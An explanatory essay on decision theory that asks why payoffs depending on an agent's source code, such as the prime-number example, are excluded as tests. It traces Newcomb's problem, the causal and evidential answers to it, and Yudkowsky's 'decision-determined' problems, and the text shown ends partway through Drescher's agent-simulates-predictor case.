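# Payoffs that depend on an agent's source code, and why decision theorists exclude them

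## What a decision problem is, and the case of the prime source code

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among the actions open to it. In its usual test cases, the agent's payoff depends on what it does, or on what someone predicts it will do. In a few proposed cases, the payoff depends instead on what the agent's program looks like. In the standard example, an agent receives a dollar if and only if the source code of its decision theory, read as a single integer, is a prime number. Nothing the agent does affects whether it gets the dollar. Many decision theorists refuse to count this as a test of a decision theory. The example comes from a 2011 forum argument about how to write decision problems as programs.

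A program's source code can be read as an integer because a computer stores the text as a string of ones and zeros, which is also a number in binary notation. At eight bits per character, a program of 1,250 characters is a number about 10,000 binary digits long. Whether that number is prime depends on every character in the file, including the spaces, the variable names, and even the comments that the computer skips.

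### Theory, program, policy, action

A decision problem specifies the available actions, what the agent knows, and what determines the payoffs. Philosophers usually draw it as a table, with a row for each option, a column for each state the world might be in, and an outcome in each cell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* starts with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying wastes effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so not studying is better in both columns, and he decides not to study. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing. The standard fix is to score each option by its expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each cell by the probability of that state if the agent takes that option, then adding up the row.

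A decision theory is a rule for choosing an action in any decision problem. Most of the rule is "pick the option with the highest expected utility." Rival theories differ in how they interpret "the probability of a state if the agent takes an option," which is used to calculate expected utility.

A decision procedure is a particular program that carries out a theory. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) points out that a theory's formula can be read as a recipe for a machine that takes in the agent's beliefs and observations, computes a value for each action, and executes the action with the highest value. Two programmers who follow that recipe will write different source code. They may use different languages, such as Python and C, or check the options in a different order, but both programs carry out the same theory.

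The policy (or strategy) is intermediate between the program and the single act. It is a function from what the agent observes to what it does, regardless of how that function is computed. In the notation of the forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an agent has source code S, a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data, and an output string Y to choose. The action is one Y, the policy is the complete list that pairs every possible X with a Y, and S is the text that generates the list. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes the step from S to the policy as compilation, so two agents with identical source code end up with the same policy, though an agent may have no way to find out what its policy does except by deciding.

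Many programs can implement one decision theory, many programs can share one policy, and many policies can choose the same action in a given situation. Knowing the action is therefore not enough to identify the policy, and knowing the policy is not enough to identify the program. A payoff that depends only on the policy must be the same for any two programs that share that policy. A payoff is source-code-dependent if it can differ between two agents with the same policy because their programs differ.

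### The prime case with small numbers

Suppose an agent chooses between two buttons and sees nothing else, so its policy is a single action. The agent could be any of three programs, each of whose source code is encoded as a four-digit number. Real programs would have much longer numbers, but four digits are enough to show what happens.

| Program | Button it presses | Is the number prime? | Pay |
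|---|---|---|---|
| 1009 | left | yes | $1 |
| 1011 | left | no (3 × 337) | $0 |
| 1013 | right | yes | $1 |

Program 1009 does the same thing as program 1011 but gets different pay, and it gets the same pay as program 1013, which does something different. An onlooker therefore can't reliably infer a program's pay from its button choice, or its button choice from its pay.

The problem looks no better from the agent's side. If the agent does not know its own number, its payoff table is this:

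| | Code is prime | Code is composite |
|---|---|---|
| Press left | $1 | $0 |
| Press right | $1 | $0 |

The two rows are identical, so if the agent thinks its code has probability *p* of being prime and regards its choice as irrelevant to that, each button has an expected payoff of *p* dollars. An agent that can read its own code and test it for primality can rule out one column, but the rows still match in the other. A decision theory is a rule for choosing among rows, so it has no basis here for preferring either button.

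The game can't be used to grade theories either, because followers of good theories don't tend to have prime source code. The prime number theorem says that near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. When N is 2 to the power 10,000, ln N is about 6,931, so about one number in 6,931 is prime. Adding a comment to a program of that size changes its number but not its policy, because the computer skips comments. A programmer who tries 100,000 different comments should expect about 14 of the resulting numbers to be prime and the rest composite. If each attempt behaves like a random draw, the chance of finding no primes is below one in a million.

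The theorem gives an average density, so it doesn't guarantee how many primes any particular batch of files will contain. The encoding can also rule out a prime. In ASCII, the newline character has the number 10, so a file that ends in a newline is an even number when read in the usual order and can't be prime unless someone deletes that last character. Apart from such exceptions, nearly any theory has a prime version and a composite version, and fixing a typo in a comment could change which of two theories wins the prime dollar. Programmers could also pad their code on purpose. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) describes a tournament of programs in which many entrants responded to a mere string of characters in the opponent's code.

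Some payoffs that depend on source code do separate decision theories. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that tells an agent to pick whichever action comes first in the alphabet. The rule is terrible in most situations, but it does very well against a predictor who rewards exactly the agents that follow it and punishes everyone else. Adding a comment to the source code doesn't help here, since every program that carries out the rule gets the money and every other program loses. The alphabet case separates theories perfectly but is just as worthless a test as the prime case, so the prime case's failure to separate them is not enough reason to exclude it. In both cases, agents who act alike can get different payoffs. For example, under the alphabet predictor, an agent who picks an apple over a pear because *a* comes before *p* gets rich, while one who picks it because she likes apples is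 punished.

### Newcomb's problem

The obvious remedy, banning any problem in which someone inspects the agent and pays according to what they find, would also ban Newcomb's problem, the most famous problem in the field.

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already studied the agent and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, her past predictions were right 99% of the time. Forum writers often name the predictor Omega, after the superintelligence from another galaxy in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret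 of Rationality*, who has been right on all 100 occasions so far.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act that would be the best news. For "the probability of the state if the agent takes the option" it uses the ordinary conditional probability of the state given the option. Given one-boxing, the probability that the box is full is 99%, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Given two-boxing, it is only 1%, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes one box, and with these sums would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

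Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act with the best expected effects. The agent's choice cannot affect the past prediction, so the probability *p* that box B is full is the same whichever act she chooses. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth the same plus $1,000. The CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, and she typically gets $1,000 because the predictor foresaw her choice.

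The CDT agent reasons column by column, just as the lazy student did, but studying causes passing, whereas taking one box does not cause anything to appear in it. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference justifies taking both boxes. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one. Researchers still use the problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) restates it and criticizes both CDT and EDT for getting the causal structure of the situation wrong.

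### Why keep one and drop the other?

Newcomb's problem resembles the prime case in ways that are awkward for anyone who accepts Newcomb's problem as a legitimate decision problem but rejects the prime case. In both, somebody examines the agent before it acts. If the agent is a program, the predictor may well do this by reading its source code, which is also how one finds out whether the code is prime. The result settles whether the big prize is there, and nothing the agent does can causally influence that. A causal decision theorist can fairly ask how the cases differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the usual defence of two-boxing is that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Everybody says much the same about the alphabet case.

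Being far-fetched is not a good reason to dismiss the prime case. A being who foresees choices with 99% accuracy is also far-fetched, and according to the same encyclopedia entry, decision theory should cover all possible decision problems, realistic or not.

Pointing to the identical rows in the prime case does not help much either, because on EDT, rows with identical payoffs can still differ in expected value. Suppose an agent knows it is one of the three programs above, thinks each equally likely, and knows which button each one presses. Half of the programs that press left are prime, and the only one that presses right is prime. Pressing left therefore has an expected payoff of 50 cents and pressing right a dollar, so EDT favours pressing right as good news about the agent's own source code. This preference disappears once the agent reads its code and learns its number, but EDT's preference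 for one-boxing disappears just as easily. Yudkowsky and Soares note that if box B is also transparent and the agent can see the million inside, EDT says to take both boxes.

A better way to find the difference is to run the three programs through Newcomb's problem. Suppose 1009 and 1011 are one-boxers, 1013 is a two-boxer, and the predictor is perfect. Programs 1009 and 1011 each get $1,000,000, and 1013 gets $1,000. Suppose we then rewrite the comments in all three files so that every number changes. This changes which programs have prime numbers, but each program's payoff stays the same. The predictor reads the code only to learn what it will output, so any other program with the same output would have earned the same money.

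We can therefore define a fair problem as one whose payoffs depend only on the agent's choices and policy, not directly on its algorithm. By this standard Newcomb's problem is fair, and the prime and alphabet cases are not. The informal version in Yudkowsky and Soares also requires that the agent's beliefs be accurate and that the outcome depend on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand, which rules out a mind reader who pays people today for what they would do in some other puzzle. The term "decision-determined problem", in use by 2010, refers to a closely related class. "Fair" is a technical term here and has nothing to do with justice, so a game that takes $1,000 from every player whatever they do counts as fair.

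The definition mentions policy as well as choices because some predictors respond to choices that the agent may never get to make. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor fills the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only that box upon seeing the million in it. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million finds the second box empty, so its payoff depends on a part of its policy that it never uses. The payoff still does not depend on how the agent's program is written, so the problem counts as fair.

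The key word in the definition is "directly". The payoff in Newcomb's problem does depend on the program, since the program fixes the policy and the policy fixes the prediction, but the program is meant to matter only in that way. With a perfect predictor, this is easy to check by swapping in a different program with the same policy and seeing whether the payoff changes. With the usual 99% accurate predictor it is less clear, because the standard story doesn't say what causes the errors. If they occur at random, at the same rate for all programs with the same policy, two one-boxing programs still have the same expected payoff. If the predictor tends to misread programs with long comments, a one-boxing program with long comments has a different expected payoff from one with short comments, so the payoff depends directly on the source code.

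A convinced two-boxer may grant all of this and still object that the definition doesn't show that the line between fair and unfair problems falls in the right place. He will say that an agent standing in front of box B has no more control over yesterday's prediction than over whether its source code is prime. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that saying agents have no say in which decision procedure they run is very different from saying they have no say in which action they output. To get the million, an agent only has to be predictably the sort that takes one box. The two-boxer agrees that he has a say in his action but denies that this gives him any say in the prediction, and the definition of a fair problem doesn't address that disagreement.

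## From Newcomb's problem to decision-determined problems, 1969 to 2010

In a footnote to the 1969 paper that brought Newcomb's problem to philosophers, Nozick specifies that the predictor leaves the second box empty if she foresees that the player will consciously randomize his choice. The player might flip a coin, for instance, or choose based on whether the next object he sees is blue.

Nozick doesn't explain the footnote, but it presumably closes a loophole, since a predictor who studies a player's mind can't learn from it how a coin will land. Oddly, two players can then take the same box and get different payoffs. A player who thinks the matter over and takes only box B finds a million dollars in it, while one who takes only box B because a coin landed heads finds nothing. If the coin lands tails, the second player takes both boxes and gets $1,000, so he averages $500.

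Nozick's players have two actions open to them, taking one box or taking both, and flipping a coin is a way of choosing between them. If the coin flip were listed as a third option, the predictor would be responding only to which option the player picks. The footnote covers only players who randomize consciously, so it leaves out a player whose brain settles close calls by noise he never notices, though he is just as hard to predict. So the first published version of Newcomb's problem already made the payoff depend partly on how the player decides. The dispute that followed was instead about whether two-boxers should be embarrassed by how little money they make.

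### "Why ain't you rich?"

People who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take two usually leave with a thousand. One-boxers asked two-boxers why, if they were so smart, they weren't rich. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), Gibbard and Harper answered that irrational people will get rich if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality.

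They supported this with a variation in which the player opens the opaque box before deciding whether to take the thousand as well. Out of a million players, 10,000 found a million dollars in the box, and only 100 of those also took the thousand. The other 9,900 left it, and said things like "if I were the sort of person who took it, I wouldn't be a millionaire." Once a player has seen the million, the choice is between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and CDT and EDT both recommend the larger sum. Nearly all the millionaires in this game therefore acted irrationally by the standards of both theories. A one-boxer who relies on EDT gets little support from the "why ain't you rich?" argument, because it counts against EDT too.

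Three years later the Princeton philosopher David Lewis took the same side in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. He wrote that "the riches were reserved for the irrational" and that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. He preferred to say that the predictor pre-rewards irrationality, to avoid implying that one-boxing causes the million to appear. He would have liked everyone to agree that, whatever rationality turns out to be, a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, but he concluded that one-boxers can consistently deny this.

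In his argument, the predictor changes her rule. Until now she has left the million for people who do what is irrational by CDT's standard. She now announces that she will leave it for people who do what is irrational by EDT's standard, whichever choice that is, and that she will never leave it if neither choice is irrational by that standard. The player knows that she is as accurate as ever.

To find out which choice is irrational, let P₁ be the probability that box B is full given that the player takes one box, and P₂ the probability that it is full given that he takes both. EDT values one-boxing at P₁ × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at P₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing is therefore the irrational choice exactly when P₁ is less than P₂ + 0.001. Lewis tries each possibility in turn:

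| Suppose the irrational choice is | Box B is then full for | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth | So the irrational choice is really |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-boxing | one-boxers | about $1,000,000 | about $1,000 | two-boxing |
| two-boxing | two-boxers | about $0 | about $1,001,000 | one-boxing |
| neither | nobody | about $0 | about $1,000 | one-boxing |

Every row is contradictory, so the game is impossible. (The last row requires a player who thinks there is less than one chance in a thousand of finding a million that the predictor said she wouldn't leave.) The predictor makes a choice good news by promising to reward it, and EDT recommends whichever choice is the best news.

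Somebody objected in discussion that the player could reason, "I always do the rational thing, so she has left nothing for me, so I should take both boxes and get my thousand." For this player one-boxing has probability zero, so P₁, which is conditional on one-boxing, is undefined, and the contradiction in the first row disappears. Lewis replied that a player who is certain what he will do has finished deliberating. If he is still deliberating, there must be something he doesn't know about himself, most likely whether he will follow the standard of rationality, so he can't assume that he will.

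Lewis called the result a standoff. Nobody can openly and reliably reward the choice that EDT advises against, so a follower of EDT can keep thinking that the one-boxers' riches prove something. Gibbard and Harper's variation doesn't refute this, because their players have already seen the million when they choose, so neither choice is further evidence about whether it is there.

Lewis's proof is about rewards for choices and doesn't rule out rewards for theories. A predictor could announce that, whatever people choose, she will leave a million dollars for everyone except followers of EDT. A follower of EDT who hears this knows that box B is empty for him either way, so he takes both boxes and gets $1,000. There is no contradiction, because the announcement doesn't make either choice better news than it was before.

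### Rachel and Irene

The philosopher James Joyce gave the two-boxer's best-known answer in his 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. In his version, a psychologist has put a million dollars in the bank account of anyone she predicted would refuse an offer of $1,000. Irene refused the offer and is rich. She asks Rachel, who took the $1,000, why she isn't rich too. Rachel answers that she isn't the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse. She knew that about herself, so she had good reason to think the million wasn't in her account and that $1,000 was the most she could get.

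Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her, and Rachel admits that she does. Joyce thinks this isn't the confession Irene takes it to be. Rachel wishes she had Irene's options, which doesn't mean she approves of Irene's choice. Irene could get $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, while Rachel could get nothing or $1,000. Each would end up richer by taking the extra $1,000.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who later co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Soares, took Irene's side in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* in January 2008. He thought Rachel envied only Irene's choice, since Irene would have been just as rich however she had arrived at it. He proposed as a general principle that a rational agent never envies someone else's mere choices, though it may envy their genes if a superbeing rewards genes.

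Yudkowsky compared Omega with two superbeings who do favour certain people. One rewards people born with a particular gene, regardless of what they choose. The other, an early form of the predictor in the alphabet case, rewards people whose rule is to pick the last option in alphabetical order. Losing to either is bad luck. Omega pays anyone who takes only box B, so Yudkowsky didn't accept that Omega was rewarding irrationality.

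In a forum post, *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected to the assumption that it is rational to act on whatever dispositions one would wish to have. A disposition can benefit its owner both through the acts it leads to and through the way other people treat her for having it. If the second benefit is large enough, the disposition may be worth having even though it leads to foolish acts. On this view, Rachel doesn't envy Irene's choice. Ideally, she would have Irene's disposition until the million is in the account, and then take the thousand as well.

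Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*, had already argued along these lines against the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from the disposition that is best for the agent to have. Parfit imagines a man who has made himself ignore threats, which is useful as long as it discourages people from threatening him. Then someone threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. If the disposition has benefited him more in the past than it will harm him now, then on one version of Gauthier's view he should keep the coconut and be blown up. Parfit saw little sense in dying for a disposition merely because it had once saved one's life.

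Yudkowsky's principle concerns whether an agent would have done better by choosing differently, not the agent's dispositions or their past benefits. Applying it requires an account of what else would have changed with the choice. Yudkowsky tried to provide one two years later.

### The Alphabetical Box and the enemy of theory Q

In 2010 Yudkowsky circulated a long manuscript on timeless decision theory (TDT), which tells an agent to choose as if it were determining the output of its own decision procedure. His version of Newcomb's problem makes the case for each answer as strong as possible. Box B has no back, so a friend of the player can see whether the million is there, though the friend can't signal to her. The player has also watched the predictor play a thousand games against people like her and predict correctly every time.

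The manuscript then discusses games that a sensible agent needn't mind losing. One is the Alphabetical Box, a version of the alphabet case with boxes, in which agents who decide by alphabetical order do better than agents who use CDT, EDT or TDT.

In another game, the predictor simply hates everyone who uses a certain decision theory, called theory Q, and treats them badly whatever they choose. Suppose she uses Newcomb's boxes and leaves box B empty for users of theory Q and full for everyone else:

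| | Uses theory Q | Uses another theory |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

A user of theory Q who takes both boxes makes the best choice available but still ends up about a million dollars poorer than his neighbour. Any theory, including TDT, could take the place of theory Q, so if losing to some conceivable predictor were enough to refute a decision theory, every decision theory would be refuted.

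Yudkowsky therefore wanted a test for when doing badly counts against an agent. We change the agent's decision, keep the way it reaches decisions the same, and ask whether it would have done better. A user of theory Q would not have done better, because the predictor ignores what he decides. In the Alphabetical Box, an agent who takes the winning box because she likes the look of it has already made the right decision and gets nothing for it, so changing her decision wouldn't help her either. But Rachel would have done better if she had been going to refuse the thousand, because the psychologist would have foreseen it and put the million in her account, so by this test her poverty counts against her.

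Joyce's Rachel would reject that last step. She would say that the bank balance was already set, so refusing the thousand would have left her with nothing. She allows only the effects of her decision to change with it, while Yudkowsky also allows the earlier prediction to change. The test therefore gives a two-boxer no new reason to take one box, but it gives a one-boxer a previously missing reason to count Newcomb's problem against CDT without also counting the Alphabetical Box against every sane theory.

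### Action-determined and decision-determined problems

The manuscript defines two classes of problem. In an action-determined problem, the mechanism that produces the outcome depends on nothing about the agent except the actions it has already taken. A vending machine is an example, since the same button gets the same drink whatever the customer was thinking. In a decision-determined problem, the mechanism may also depend on what the agent will choose in decisions it really faces, but on nothing else about the agent. Both classes allow for chance, as long as the agent's actions or decisions fix the probability of each outcome.

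Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, but the reverse isn't true. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the predictor fills the box before the agent acts.

| Problem | What the mechanism responds to | Action-determined? | Decision-determined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machine | the button pressed | yes | yes |
| Newcomb's problem | the choice the agent will make | no | yes |
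| Newcomb's problem with Nozick's footnote | the choice, and whether the agent randomizes | no | only if flipping a coin counts as an option |
| Alphabetical Box | the rule the agent uses | no | no |
| Enemy of theory Q | the theory the agent uses | no | no |
| Prime source code | the text of the agent's program | no | no |

Both definitions are about the mechanism, not the observed results. To see why, suppose that in an epidemic one vaccine protects 95 people in 100 and another protects 60. Followers of one decision theory all choose the first vaccine, and followers of another all choose the second. If everyone is exposed, 5% of the first group and 40% of the second fall ill. A rule that results must not vary with the agent's theory would exclude this problem. But each person's protection depends only on which vaccine they had, and followers of the second theory would have been just as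 safe as the others with the first vaccine. Such a rule would exclude every problem in which one theory's followers did better than another's, so no theory could ever win.

Individual results are even less helpful. Someone who took the better vaccine chose correctly even if she falls ill and a neighbour who took the worse one stays healthy.

Results can also make a payoff seem to depend on a choice when it doesn't. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright retell Nozick's case of Joe, whose father is either Stu or Tom. Stu, but not Tom, died of an inheritable disease that is genetically linked to a liking for academic life. Joe would enjoy being an academic, but he reasons that if he goes into athletics, he is less likely to be Stu's son and so less likely to get the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career that way. A table of careers and illnesses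 would show that academics get the disease more often than athletes, but Joe's career doesn't affect who his father was.

A two-boxer will say that Newcomb's problem is just like this, with the prediction in place of the father. In another footnote, Nozick noted a difference. Part of the explanation of what is in the box refers to the player's action, even if only as something the predictor believed would happen, while an explanation of Joe's genes doesn't mention his choice of career. Nozick didn't develop the point, but Yudkowsky's second definition uses it, because it depends on whether the mechanism refers to the agent's choice.

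Forum readers soon found a case in which it was hard to say whether the problem was decision-determined. Both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the agent means to take only box B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. The predictor will be correct whether she predicts one-boxing and fills box B or predicts two-boxing and leaves it empty. The agent's decisions don't settle which she does, so something else must, such as a wish to save money. Gary Drescher, whose 2006 book *Good and Real* discusses the transparent version, replied that his predictor asks only what the agent would do on seeing the million, and that question has a single answer.

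Drescher's version avoids the tie but fits the 2010 definition awkwardly, because the predictor may be responding to a choice the agent never faces.

Another reader doubted that anyone could establish that an outcome depends only on the decision. You can show that A depends on B by finding a case where learning about B tells you something about A. But failing to find a link between A and C may only mean that you haven't worked out the consequences of what you know. The reply was that a single exception is enough to show that a problem isn't decision-determined. That is true, but it only helps to rule problems out. To show that a problem is decision-determined, you have to know how its mechanism works, which in a thought experiment the author can stipulate.

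### Gloria

Yudkowsky used the definition to argue that there is a best way to choose in decision-determined problems. He imagined an agent called Gloria who knows which outcomes go with which decisions in the problem she faces. She calculates the expected utility V(d) of the outcomes that go with each available decision d, then makes the decision with the highest value, d*.

Suppose a rival makes some decision d. Because the problem is decision-determined, his expected utility depends on nothing about him except d, so it is V(d), the same as Gloria's would have been if she had made that decision. Gloria chose d* because no decision has a higher value. So V(d) is at most V(d*), and no rival can expect to do better than Gloria, however he arrives at his choice.

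The argument is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the definition. It leaves open how Gloria learns the map from decisions to outcomes, and whether any particular theory, such as TDT, always chooses as she does. Other writers later picked a theory and built problems that look decision-determined but on which that theory fails. Gloria must also be able to make every decision the map covers.

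Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor shows the argument at work. Nozick said only that the player has "enormous confidence" in the predictor, and Schmidtz and Wright make this a 90% chance of a correct prediction, whichever choice the player makes. The map is then:

- Take one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000.
- Take both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

Gloria takes one box. The argument is about expected payoffs, and hers is $799,000 higher than a two-boxer's, although one two-boxer in ten will win $1,001,000, more than Gloria can win in a single game.

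A track record of 90% doesn't necessarily give these numbers. Schmidtz and Wright mention in a note that the philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out that "right 90% of the time" can naturally mean that 90% of the people the predictor expected to one-box did so, which is a different quantity. Suppose the predictor plays 1,000 people and expects 950 to one-box and 50 to two-box, and that 90% of each group does as expected. Then 855 of the first group and 5 of the second take one box, so 855 of the 860 one-boxers find the million, or 99.4%. The two-boxers are 95 from the first group and 45 from the second, so 95 of the 140 find it, or 67.9%. One-boxing is now worth about $994,000 and two-boxing about $680,000. One-boxing is still better, but its lead has dropped from $799,000 to about $315,000. Gloria needs the probability of each outcome given each decision, and she may not be able to get that from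 the predictor's track record.

A causal decision theorist can accept every step of Gloria's argument and still take both boxes. He agrees that people who choose as Gloria does will be richer on average, but says, as Lewis does, that this is because the predictor gave them better boxes to choose from. Schmidtz and Wright take a middle position. If they knew only that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers about $100,000, they would take just the opaque box, because they couldn't rule out that their choice influences its contents. They would take both if they knew that their choice had no influence, or if the opaque box became transparent. Gloria's argument shows which way of choosing earns the most on these problems, but not that earning the most makes a choice rational, which later defenders of TDT's successors had to argue separately.

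### Where Gloria's argument would break

If the outcome depends on the agent's algorithm as well as its decision, the map gives a value V(d, a) for decision d made by algorithm a. If Gloria runs algorithm g, she can get at most the highest value of V(d, g), while a rival running algorithm a gets V(d, a). The argument depended on the rival getting what Gloria would have got by making the same decision, which is no longer true. Against the enemy of theory Q, if Gloria runs theory Q, her best choice gets her $1,000, while a rival who makes the same choice gets $1,001,000.

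The dependence can be much harder to spot than that. Suppose the predictor reads 80% of people perfectly but cannot read the other 20% at all. For those people, she tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box.

| | People she can read | People she can't read |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $500,000 on average |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $501,000 on average |

Her overall accuracy is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50%, which is 90%. If both kinds of people are equally likely to one-box, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000, as before. Nobody could tell this game from the decision-determined one by those averages. But someone the predictor can't read does $1,000 better, on average, by taking both boxes. If Gloria were unreadable and relied on the published averages, she would wrongly take one box. Even with the right map for her own algorithm, she would get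 $501,000 on average, while readable one-boxers got $1 million.

### Is it arbitrary to reward predicted choices?

The definition gives choices a special status among the facts about an agent, and a defender of CDT can ask why. A mind reader might pay people to believe that the sky is green, but nobody would conclude that rational people ought to believe it. Omega also reads people's minds and pays them according to what she finds, in her case a future choice. It isn't obvious why a decision theory should have to do well in Omega's game when nobody has to do well in the first mind reader's.

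Gloria's argument doesn't help here, because it works equally well for beliefs. A problem is sky-belief-determined if its payoffs depend only on what colour the agent thinks the sky is. No agent can do better on these problems than one who knows which belief pays best and can adopt beliefs at will. If the theorem justified caring about predicted choices, this parallel result would justify believing that the sky is green when paid to.

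Yudkowsky replied that people have ordinary reasons to care about what others will choose, and he illustrated this with Parfit's hitchhiker, from the 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A traveller's car has broken down in the desert, and the only other driver for miles stops beside him. The traveller can't pay now, but he promises a large reward if the driver takes him home. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, and he never does what would be worse for him. He therefore knows that he will break the promise. Because he can't lie convincingly, the driver can tell and leaves him there.

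Suppose the ride is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller and the reward is $1,000. A traveller who would pay gets the ride and ends up $999,000 better off, while one who wouldn't pay gets nothing. Under CDT, he should not pay once he is home, because paying can't affect a ride that has already happened. He should not pay under EDT either, because he already knows he is home and paying would bring him no further good news. A traveller who follows either theory therefore wouldn't pay, and so is left in the desert.

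The driver wants his $1,000, and whether he gets it depends on what the traveller will do at the end of the trip. A bank likewise wants to know whether a borrower will repay. Paying strangers for their views on the colour of the sky serves no comparable purpose. Anyone who lives among people who try to predict each other's behaviour will therefore keep meeting problems in which predicted choices matter, and a decision theory that handles these problems badly will leave its users worse off.

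Prediction in this sense doesn't need a predictor. Lewis had argued in 1979 that any process capable of yielding a prediction is enough, and that the best example is a replica of the player in a replica of his situation. Two people who reason alike come close to this. Schmidtz and Wright draw the same comparison for the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two partners does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. They say that if your partner is very like you, your decision to cooperate is evidence that he will too, but that this evidence is no reason to cooperate if you know your choice has no influence on his.

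None of this shows that the traveller ought to pay. Parfit used the case to argue that purely self-interested people may have good reason to become disposed to keep promises that are against their interests, even though keeping them would be irrational when the time came. The man with the coconut is in a similar position, since he has already benefited from his disposition and has yet to lose by it. But the hitchhiker case does show that rewards for predicted choices are a normal part of life, which is enough to answer the charge of arbitrariness.

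Yudkowsky admitted, however, that the hitchhiker's problem as it would occur in real life isn't purely decision-determined. A human driver can't see the traveller's future choice. He judges it from a face, a voice and a few minutes of conversation, and these depend on much besides what the traveller will do. One traveller who fully intends to pay may stammer and be left behind, while another who intends to cheat may have an open, trustworthy face. Suppose the chances of getting the ride are as follows:

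| | Would pay | Would not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-looking traveller | 95%, worth $949,050 | 30%, worth $300,000 |
| Shifty-looking traveller | 20%, worth $199,800 | 5%, worth $50,000 |

The honest-looking cheat expects to do better than the shifty-looking man who would pay, so Gloria's guarantee that no rival can do better no longer holds. Her advice still holds, because each traveller does better as someone who would pay than as someone who wouldn't. It would fail if the driver relied so heavily on looks that a shifty-looking traveller had a 5% chance of a ride whether or not he would pay, because being someone who pays would then only cost him money.

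## The 2011 proposal to keep source code out by types

In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and ends up with less money as a result. Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, posted it on the discussion site LessWrong in 2011 as *Example decision theory problem*. Commenters argued about whether it was a proper decision problem. One of them proposed rules for writing problems as programs, and made up the prime source code example to show the kind of problem the rules would exclude.

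### Agent simulates predictor

The agent in Drescher's case follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses a policy rather than a single act, and it chooses as if it were setting its algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs. It takes one box when the predictor works by running a copy of it, because the copy does whatever the agent does.

Drescher's agent can simulate the predictor in full detail. The predictor can't do the same to the agent. She only knows, in general terms, which decision theory it follows and how powerful it is. The game then goes like this:

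1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what she will predict.
2. From the agent's point of view, box B is now certainly full or certainly empty, and supposing that it takes one box or two doesn't alter that certainty. Two boxes are worth $1,000 more, so it takes both.
3. The predictor can work out steps 1 and 2 without simulating anything. She leaves box B empty.
4. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent goes home with $1,000.

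Nobody has made a false prediction, but a program whose only instruction is "take only box B" would have earned a million dollars, because even a weak predictor can tell what it does. Drescher credited Wei Dai and others, who had already found the same problem in versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a simpler game with the same flaw. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that UDT agents are very good predictors, so she writes 9 and trusts the agent to foresee it. The agent does, and writes 1, so the human gets $9, as would a stone with a 9 painted on it.

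Slepnev turned Drescher's story into a problem about proofs. The agent checks every proof up to some length M and picks the action for which it has proved the highest payoff. The predictor checks proofs up to a much shorter length N, and fills the boxes according to whatever she can prove about the agent's choice. She also has an axiom that the agent lacks, which is that the agent's proof system is consistent. (By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.)

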